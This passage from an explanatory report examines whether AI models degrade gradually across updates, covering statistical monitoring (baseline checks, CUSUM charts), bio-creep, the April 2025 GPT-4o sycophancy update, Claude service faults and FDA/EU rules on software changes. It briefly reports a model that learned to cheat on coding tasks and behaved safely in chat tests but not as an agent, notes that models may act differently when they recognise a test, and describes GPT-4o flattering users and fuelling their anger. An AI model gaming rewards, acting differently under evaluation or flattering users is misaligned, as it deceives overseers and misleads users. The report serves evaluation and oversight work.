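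This only illustrates what the two checks would do with these scores, since Guo and colleagues used a fixed baseline in their own monitor. When they set its tolerance to 2% instead of 15%, the safety score after three domains was 85.8 instead of 82.7. The average score on the new domains was only slightly lower, at 60.9 instead of 61.6, partly because a failed check led to retraining rather than rejection of the update.

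A fixed-baseline check shows that a model has declined, but not which update caused the decline. In the table, the finance update fails even though it caused only 1.8 points of the loss, because earlier updates caused most of it. A developer therefore has good reason to run both checks.

### How many prompts does a small drop need?

That example treats every score as exact. In practice, a score depends on which prompts happen to be in the test and on the model's partly random choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, for a pass rate p on n independent prompts:

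√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model refuses 90% of 200 harmful requests, the standard error of its refusal rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 points. If the developer tests two versions on separate sets of prompts, both scores have this error, so the standard error of the difference is about 3 points.

A 5% tolerance allows this model to drop by 4.5 points. With 200 prompts per version, an unchanged model would fail the check about one time in 15, and a model that had really lost two points would fail about one time in five. Over five such losses, at least one check would probably fail, but a developer who reran the failed check with new prompts would usually see a pass. A fixed-baseline check is much more reliable because, after five losses, the total loss is five times as large while the noise has hardly changed. The model then refuses 80% of harmful requests and would fail a comparison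 with the original about 94% of the time.

A larger test would not rescue the previous-version check at this tolerance. It would confirm that each loss is two points, which the rule allows. The developer would have to tighten the rule as well, and then the number of prompts becomes the obstacle. To detect a fall from 90% to 88%, Miller's formula for the number of independent prompts per version gives

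n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a drop of one point, the same calculation gives a sample size of nearly 15,000. The fine-tuning studies that measured cumulative harm used 200 and 240 harmful requests.

Testing both versions on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because a prompt that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, and that part of the noise cancels out. Only the prompts on which the versions differ matter. Suppose that, out of all requests, the new version answers 3% that the old one refused and refuses 1% that the old one answered. The refusal rate has fallen by two percentage points, and about 780 prompts are enough to detect the drop. If the versions differ on more prompts, with 6% changing one way and 4%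 the other, the developer needs nearly 2,000 to detect the same two-point drop.

Collecting several answers to each prompt also helps. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the randomness of a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging out that randomness can reveal differences several times smaller.

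Rewording the same requests is a poor way to reach 3,800, because the answers to ten versions of one question tend to agree. Miller calculated the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. It was three times as large when the calculation accounted for the shared passages as when it treated every question as independent.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how large a change a small test can miss. Kaplan first gave each model the same questions twice to see how much the scores varied when nothing had changed. On a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest drop the test would detect 80% of the time was between 11 and 23 points, depending on the model and its settings. In one comparison, Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of the requests before training on 6,000 correct medical answers and 79% afterwards.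 This eight-point drop is serious, but with so few requests it was within the noise. A better automated scorer would hardly have helped, since scoring errors made up only 2% to 16% of the variability.

Kaplan therefore reports the largest change that the data still allow alongside every finding of "no change". Few published scores include anything similar. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, reanalysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

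If an update passes unless the test shows a significant drop, it is more likely to pass when the test has fewer prompts. For example, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, makers of medical AI software in China need no new submission after adding training data unless performance differs significantly from the last registration. A rule can instead require evidence that the loss is smaller than a set margin, which makes updates harder to approve with fewer prompts. With 200 prompts per version and a margin of five points, even an unchanged model would pass only about half the time.

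### Bio-creep

In drug research, non-inferiority trials test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by no more than a small margin. If each new drug is compared only with the most recently approved one, approved drugs can gradually get worse even though each passed its trial. Researchers call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software whose maker keeps proposing updates. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update counted as acceptable if it lost no more than 0.05, or five percentage points, on either measure and improved on at least one. They compared six policies:

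- never update the first model;
- approve every proposal without a test;
- test each proposal against the last approved model;
- test each proposal against the first model;
- test each proposal against every model approved so far, with a cap on the expected number of bad approvals;
- do the same, but raise the cap when the maker proves an improvement.

In the first simulation, each proposal lost half the margin (2.5 points) on one measure and gained a quarter of it (1.25 points) on the other. The measure that lost points alternated with each update, so two successive updates left the software 1.25 points worse on both. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. The table gives averages over 50 runs of each simulation. Specificity was nearly the same as sensitivity throughout.

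| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | All | Not reported | 76.2% |
| Test against last approved | 8.9 | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| Test against first | 1.2 | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Test against all, fixed cap | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.7% |
| Test against all, cap that can rise | 0.9 | 77.7% | 78.7% |

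Comparing each proposed update with the last approved model produced bio-creep: the software lost about seven points on both measures over nearly nine updates. This could happen without any test errors, because every proposal was acceptable compared with the model it would replace. The fault is in the rule, which allows small losses to add up. Even if B is an acceptable replacement for A, and C for B, C can be an unacceptable replacement for A.

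Comparing each update with the first model nearly stopped the steady decline, but did badly when the quality of the proposed updates went up and down. The first model in that simulation had a sensitivity of only about 70%, so once the software had reached 80%, a version that lost most of this gain could still beat the first model and win approval. The policy approved 42 updates, good and bad, and the final model had a sensitivity of 75%. This was the worst result among the policies that tested updates, though Feng and colleagues describe it as the worst without that qualification. By their figures, approving everything had a slightly lower average and never updating had a much lower one.

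A fixed baseline therefore protects a model's original performance but not its later gains. If later safety training raises a model's refusal rate from 85% to 95%, a check that allows a 5% drop from the original rate will still accept a fall to 81%. The developer can prevent this by raising the baseline after a clear improvement and never lowering it.

The two policies that test against every approved model have much the same effect. They start with the oldest model and stop at the first comparison the proposal fails. Barring testing errors, the software then stays within five points of its best approved version on each measure, however many updates there are.

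These policies also address the mistakes that accumulate over repeated tests. If each of 15 unacceptable proposals has a 5% chance of slipping through, the expected number of bad approvals is 0.75. The policy with a fixed cap keeps that number at or below 0.2 in any 15-round window. Each test uses part of this 0.2 budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. Spread evenly, the budget allows each proposal about a 1.3% chance of wrongful approval instead of 5%.

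Under the other controlled policy, a maker can earn a larger budget. An approved model that proves better than the current benchmark on both measures becomes the new benchmark, and each new benchmark in the window adds another 0.2 to the budget. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward approvals alone, because a maker could collect them by switching back and forth between two models that are each an acceptable replacement for the other.

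Stricter testing delays good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the approved model on both measures, average sensitivity was 79% if everything passed, 77% if proposals were compared with the last approved model, and about 75% to 76% under the controlled policies. The policies also depend on fairly stable conditions. In a simulation where the ranking of the models kept changing, bad proposals looked good at certain moments. The policy with a fixed cap then averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

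The maker in these simulations follows a script, so the simulations show that bio-creep can happen under a reasonable-looking rule, but not how often it does. Language models are also evaluated on far more than two measures. With a hundred benchmarks, nearly every update will improve on at least one, so requiring an improvement would exclude almost nothing. Requiring that no benchmark fall by more than the margin would exclude too much, because even a harmless update will appear to do so on some benchmark by chance. A developer would have to choose a few behaviours that no update may weaken and test those with enough prompts to distinguish a real loss from chance.

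### Adding up small shortfalls

A fixed-baseline check uses only the newest score, so six slightly low scores in a row count no more than one. Engineers who monitor factory processes detect such patterns with a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. Each point on a CUSUM chart reflects every sample so far, rather than just one as on an ordinary control chart, according to the software company SAS.

To watch for a decline, the chart keeps a running total, S, of how far the scores fall short of a target:

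new S = max(0, old S + target − score − k)

The developer raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary noise from building up. S also never goes below zero, so a long run of good scores can't hide a later decline.

Suppose an update lowers a model's refusal rate from 90% to 88%, and the developer tests the model every week on 200 new prompts. The standard error of each weekly score is about two points. A common default sets k at half a standard error (1 point here) and h at five standard errors (10 points). The scores in this table are invented but typical of such a model.

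| Week | Score | Shortfall from 90 | Shortfall minus k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 90.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 85.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 89.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 88.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 86.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 |

An ordinary control chart raises an alarm when a single score is more than three standard errors from the target, which here means below 84. No score comes close to that, but the running total passes 10 in the ninth week.

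The statistics software company JMP has published the average number of tests before each kind of chart, with these default settings, raises an alarm. The second column converts the drop into points on a 200-prompt refusal test.

| True drop, in standard errors | Drop in refusal rate | Ordinary chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | About 0.5 points | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | About 1 point | 155 | 38 |
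| 1 | About 2 points | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | About 4 points | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | About 6 points | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The running total detects a two-point drop after an average of 10 tests, compared with 44 for the ordinary chart. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for a six-point drop. The protected Llama model in the earlier example declined so quickly that a running total would not have helped. If its scores had a standard error of two points, the total after each update would be 0.6, 3.9, 9.1 and 16.1, passing 10 at the fourth update, one later than the fixed-baseline check.

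The top row of the table shows that even with no drop, the CUSUM chart raises an alarm once in 465 tests on average. With one test a week, that is a false alarm about every nine years, but a developer who tracks 20 behaviours weekly would get one roughly every 23 weeks. Both charts in the table also react to rises, and a chart that reacted only to drops would raise about half as many false alarms. The intervals between false alarms also vary a lot. SigmaXL, another statistics software company, gives a median of 255 tests for a chart that averages about 370, so half of the first false alarms come within 255 tests.

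Lowering h speeds up detection but makes false alarms more frequent. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, setting k to half the drop the developer most wants to detect gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms.

A developer can also update the total after every reply. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a version for yes-or-no outcomes that hospitals use to monitor surgeons. Each outcome changes the total according to how much more likely it is at an unacceptable rate than at an acceptable one. If 10% harmful compliance is acceptable and 12% is not, a harmful answer adds ln(0.12/0.10), or 0.182, and a refusal subtracts ln(0.90/0.88), or 0.022, so about eight refusals cancel one harmful answer. A model at 10% produces nine refusals for every harmful answer, so its total keeps falling back to zero,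 while a model at 12% produces only about seven, so its total climbs.

The chart needs about as many prompts as one large test. Ten tests with 200 prompts each use 2,000 prompts, and one large test would need about 1,900 to detect a two-point drop from a known rate. The chart's advantage is that the developer can combine tests already run, without knowing when the drop began. But if the developer also releases an update every week, about nine more updates will be out before a two-point drop raises an alarm.

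The target also has to be accurate. A developer who tested the original on only 200 prompts might measure 90% when the true rate was 88%. The chart would then raise an alarm after about ten tests even though the model had not changed. The baseline test should therefore use many more prompts than the routine checks, which is practical because the developer needs to run it only once.

### When the test measures the wrong behaviour

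More prompts make a score more precise, but they don't help reveal a problem if they only test a setting in which the model still behaves well. Kaplan produced a clear example of this by training copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that were subtly harmful. The training also affected behaviour unrelated to medicine. One set of 30 questions, each worded six ways, tested whether the model would seek more resources, access or influence than its task required.

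Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and its operator can switch this off. The table shows how many points lower each copy's rate of acceptable answers was than that of a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop with reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Drop with reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

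Both figures in each column come from the same weights. With 75% harmful data and reasoning on, the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.4, so a developer could fairly conclude that this behaviour had barely changed in that setting. With reasoning off, the model was 30 points worse. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on. If every test had reasoning on, neither a fixed baseline nor a running total would have revealed the change. This matters because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money.

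Kaplan used deliberately harmful data, two small models and separate training runs rather than a series of updates. The experiment therefore shows how a test that looks sound can miss a large change, but it doesn't show whether ordinary updates cause such changes.

An average can hide a loss even when the test measures the behaviour that got worse. In an early run with seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear declines in two of them while the overall score did not change. With seven equally weighted measures, a drop of 14 points in one lowers the average by only two, and small gains in the others can cancel that. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by setting a separate margin for each measure, but this causes more false alarms.

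Repair can make the mismatch worse if the developer trains on material that resembles the test. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that learned to cheat in coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training on chat prompts, it looked safe in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Kaplan could not rule out that this had affected the results, but found no sign of it, since the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others.

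Testing more behaviours in more settings, including with reasoning on and off, covers only problems that somebody has already thought of. A chart of refusal rates, however sensitive, would not have shown the flattery in the 2025 update of GPT-4o. Measurements inside the model have the same limitation. In Kaplan's experiment, internal readings rose steadily with the share of harmful data even while the answers with reasoning on stayed the same, but those readings tracked seven traits that other researchers had chosen in advance.

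## Has slow, unnoticed degradation happened in deployed systems?

No clear case is public. In the failures that developers have described in detail, the cause was one faulty release or a few overlapping ones, and users complained within days or weeks. Most of these failures did not involve the model's weights. This evidence against slow degradation is weaker than it seems, because a decline that nobody noticed would not be reported.

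### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and tests that. For this update, the adjustments concerned fresher data, memory and user feedback, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers.

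The three changes may add up as the worker's three tasks did, which were each safe for the shoulder but unsafe together. Each change alone may shift the balance towards flattery too little for the flattering answer to win, but the combined shift may be enough.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the good results with users. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that the update had changed the weights as well as the instructions, and estimates that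 the episode lasted about three and a half days.

As with repetitive strain, changes that looked harmless separately did harm together. But they arrived in a single update, so the case doesn't show harm accumulating from one release to the next. It also doesn't show that each change was too small to notice, since nobody was measuring flattery and one change may have caused most of it. The problem was also detected quickly, and OpenAI did test the combined changes, but for the wrong behaviours.

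GPT-4o could have become more flattering gradually before the sudden increase. OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and without a release test for sycophancy, the company had no routine way to tell whether they were having this effect. If so, going back one version would have undone only the most recent increase. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window, GPT-4o produced three times as much sycophancy and other harmful behaviour as its successor, GPT-5. That result can't show whether the earlier updates were responsible.

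OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A brief trial is a poor test for flattery because people may enjoy it at first and come to distrust it later.

### Losses of quality that lasted longer

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this far more common, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed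 the most probable next word from consideration.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests would also have made it hard to detect. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers and half of those answers were spoiled, the average score would have dropped by only 0.4 points. Some users had a much worse experience than average because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. The first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late August.

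The third fault somewhat resembles latent damage, because a weakness stayed hidden for months until a later change exposed it. The fault came from a flaw in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide the flaw. When they removed it in August, believing they had fixed the cause, the flaw began to affect answers. However, nothing suggests that the flaw had grown in the meantime.

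In 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes behind the complaints. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its text short.

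The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, uneven decline. The losses did not accumulate, though, because Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the bug before it introduced the third. The first change was also a deliberate tradeoff, since internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and Anthropic explained the new default to users. The instructions to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

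OpenAI had a less conclusive case. Complaints about Codex, its programming agent, increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week of full-time investigation that found no large fault, but did find slightly worse performance on some older hardware, a bug that affected under 0.25% of sessions, and a change in how people used the tool. Codex replaces a conversation with a summary when it nears the maximum length, and more sessions were reaching that point. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. This is a case of harm from repeated small steps, but starting a new session removes the harm.

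| Case | Cause | Who noticed first | Time until fix or rollback | New weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes combined | Some testers, then users | 3 to 4 days | Yes |
| Claude, August 2025 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Users | 30 days | No |
| Claude, August 2025 | Wrong characters in answers | Users | 8 days | No |
| Claude, August 2025 | Compiler flaw | Users | About 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | No |
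| Codex, autumn 2025 | Small faults and changed use | Users | No clear start | None found |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Less reasoning by default | Users | 34 days | No |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Bug that deleted reasoning | Users | 15 days | No |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Instructions to be brief | Anthropic, through broader tests | 4 days | No |

Only the GPT-4o update involved new weights, so the other cases provide little evidence about degradation from training. They are better evidence about testing, because users repeatedly noticed losses that the developers' tests had missed.

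### Repeated tests of public models

An outsider can look for a decline by giving successive versions of a model the same test. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Many people took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper, reports a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4's March version nearly always answered "prime" and its June version nearly always answered "composite", so the apparent collapse in accuracy was largely a change in the model's default answer. The critique also objects to the programming test, which checked whether an answer would run as it stood but not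 whether the code was correct. The June version often failed because it added text around its code.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The two tests probably differed because the critics used only composites with no prime factor below 30, while about 95% of the composites in that range have one. The March version of GPT-4 could presumably identify many of these easier cases when it worked step by step, as the prompt instructed. The June version did not follow this instruction, and its average answer was about four characters long, down from 638. Without the instruction, even the March version scored only 60%.

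GPT-4's behaviour had therefore changed a great deal, but this doesn't show that it had lost mathematical ability. The change was far larger than chance variation. According to Kaplan, when the same version was asked the same questions twice, its answers differed only 3% to 7% of the time. The June version of GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions and did better on questions that required combining several facts. With only two versions to compare, the study can't show whether any of these changes built up gradually.

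Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, in conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed for the better between the two tests. They also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, which most researchers use, as in the public chat window. Outside researchers can therefore miss a decline that users experience, or find one that users don't.

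Comparisons of successive generations mostly show ups and downs:

- Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of four model families. Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models.
- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine families on 40 scenarios. Five families improved and four got worse, with the clearest declines in Grok (23 points) and GPT (15 points).
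- *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 19% of the time on Gemma 2, 34% on Gemma 3 and 12% on Gemma 4, though with only three runs per model.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, across 72 models, those released later generally committed fewer safety violations. GPT and Claude improved consistently.

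GPT and Claude did worse over time in the first study and better in the last, so the trend depends on which behaviour researchers measure. None of these results shows a steady decline across many versions. They are also weak evidence about wear, because a new generation can be a separately trained model that inherits no damage from the old one.

The choice of versions and prompts can also hide a decline. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between how often models' code worked and how often it was secure. For three model families the gap widened and then narrowed, so comparing only the first and newest versions would have shown an improvement and missed the decline in between. In the Gemma study, attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1% to 8% of the time. A developer who reuses old attacks may see a large improvement even if the new model has as many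 weaknesses of its own.

Public fine-tuned models are closer to the experiments on updates. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared such models with the original developers' safety-trained models. The eight fine-tuned models in the small Llama group scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety, while those in the Qwen group showed no average loss.

Two models account for about four-fifths of the Llama group's loss, but one of them is the original Llama before it was trained to follow instructions, so its lower score does not reflect degradation. The median loss was about 2.5 points, small enough for many tests to miss. The safety score may also be insensitive, since it fell by only 1.9 points for a model whose maker had deliberately tried to remove its refusals. Han and Takahashi did not examine chains, in which one developer fine-tunes a model that another has already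 fine-tuned. Chains would better test whether small losses add up outside the laboratory.

### When the model stays the same but the world changes

A model can also lose accuracy without being updated. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four standard kinds of prediction model on 32 datasets, covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. The researchers trained each model on one year of data, left it unchanged and tested it on later data. They then divided its later error by its initial error, so a result of 2 means the error has doubled.

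Accuracy declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others did well for a long time and then failed abruptly, much like metal under fatigue. One neural network was accurate for about a year before it began to fail, while a simpler model stayed accurate on the same weather records. In some models, the typical error stayed steady while the worst errors grew, so tracking only the typical error would have missed the decline.

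The resemblance to strain is superficial, because use does not wear out a fixed model. The growing error must come from changes in the data. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes, and found that visible shifts in the data did not reliably predict which models would fail. They simulated deployments of much simpler systems than language models, but a language model's knowledge can become outdated in the same way.

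A fixed-baseline check also can't detect this kind of decline, because the score stays the same if neither the model nor the test changes. A developer has to test the model on recent cases to see the decline.

### What the public record leaves out

A case becomes public only if somebody notices it, the developer confirms it, and somebody publishes it. A sudden fault is more likely to meet all three conditions, because complaints rise around a particular date and engineers can test whether undoing a release from that date fixes the problem. If a model loses half a point at each of twenty updates, no date stands out, and recent users have never seen the better version. The published cases are therefore a biased sample, and the lack of slow declines among them doesn't show that such declines are rare.

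Outsiders can do little to fill the gap. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders enough information to verify that the model in use was the one the company had tested. Only two published a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently refers to. These names can stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times. Six of the nine companies had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside testing.

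Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 publicly available model services every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities can shift after as little as one step of fine-tuning. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. Their method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, or show whether a change made the model better or worse.

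The method used by Chauvin and colleagues could also miss a slow drift. They compared each day's results with those of the day before, and counted a change only if the difference was far outside the usual range. Many small changes could each go unnoticed, as they can when a new version is compared only with the previous one. They mention the cumulative-sum chart as a possible improvement.

Complaints can also mislead by suggesting a decline that has not happened. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison says such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but reports a fault that did lower the quality of some Claude answers for 56.5 hours.

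Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with nearly 1.3 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They used only models whose versions had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that rated both answers as bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. In 14 pairs that people compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model in each pair kept winning about as often as before.

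The most likely explanation is that better models had raised people's expectations. The same voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from their first vote. Harder questions could explain part of the rise, and the researchers did not have the text of the questions. But the rise remained after they accounted for language, subject and difficulty ratings.

Therefore, neither an increase in complaints nor a lack of them reliably shows whether a system has degraded. Programmers have good reason to complain when their tools get worse, but someone who asks for dangerous instructions has no reason to complain about receiving them. Users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release also liked it.

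## Do rules for releasing updates count small changes together?

Under American guidance on medical software, manufacturers should consider the combined effect of every change since the regulator last cleared the device. EU rules on AI don't specify whether small changes are counted together. Some AI companies' policies have counted accumulated fine-tuning, but mainly to find out whether a model had become more capable rather than less safe.

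### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear many medical devices before anyone can sell them. Manufacturers usually apply with a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which FDA still lists as final guidance, a software change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer makes this judgement and records it. If the risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer needs to submit a new 510(k) even if test results are good.

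The manufacturer should compare each new version with the one FDA most recently cleared, even if several versions have come out since. When the "cumulative effect" of the changes crosses the threshold, the manufacturer needs to submit a new 510(k). That submission should also describe earlier changes that did not need a submission on their own, if they concern details that a first 510(k) would have covered.

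Suppose a program detects 90% of tumours when FDA clears it, and the manufacturer considers a loss of more than three points significant. (FDA sets no such number.) Four updates then each lower the detection rate by one point. Each update would pass if compared only with the previous version, but the fourth brings the rate to 86%, four points below the cleared version, and so needs a submission. If FDA clears the program at 86%, later updates are compared with that version instead. Bio-creep could therefore continue from one clearance to the next, though FDA would review the program each time.

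A change that only returns a device to its cleared specifications probably needs no submission. A manufacturer that notices a decline can therefore usually undo it without waiting for FDA.

### Approving changes in advance

This approach is awkward for software that learns continually, because retraining often requires a new submission. In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, FDA suggested letting manufacturers submit a plan for future changes with the first version. One part of the plan would set out a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The other would explain how the manufacturer would collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it.

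If a change stayed within the plan, the manufacturer would only have to record it. If the manufacturer wanted to revise the plan without changing the device's intended use, FDA might do a shorter, "focused" review. Some changes would be too large for any plan. For example, a program that uses photographs to track how scars heal could not become a melanoma test this way.

The current version of this idea is the predetermined change control plan, which FDA covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that manufacturers with such a plan need no new application for each change it covers. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them,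 and their likely impact. FDA also wants manufacturers to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes, so some of the cumulative assessment happens before the first update.

Whether a plan prevents gradual decline depends on how it defines an acceptable update. If the program must always detect at least 88% of tumours, small losses can't take it below that level. A rule that only requires each version to come within one point of the previous one would allow bio-creep. The 2019 paper called for reasonable assurance that performance would be "improved or maintained", which could describe either rule. FDA can reject a plan with the weaker rule only if its reviewers notice the problem.

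### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and programs that rank job applicants. Providers must show in a conformity assessment that their systems meet these requirements. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for many such systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, so there is little experience of how regulators will treat updates.

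A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The initial assessment thus works as a fixed baseline. But the definition refers to "a change" and doesn't specify how to treat a series of changes. One of CERRE's examples is a company that regularly retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well it performs for different demographic groups. If each retraining lowered accuracy for older applicants by one point, the company could argue every time that the change was routine. A regulator could reply that the system no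 longer met the requirements after six such changes, regardless of which one caused the failure.

As with the American plans, a provider can describe future changes in the initial assessment. Planned changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if they stay within the limits assessed. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment.

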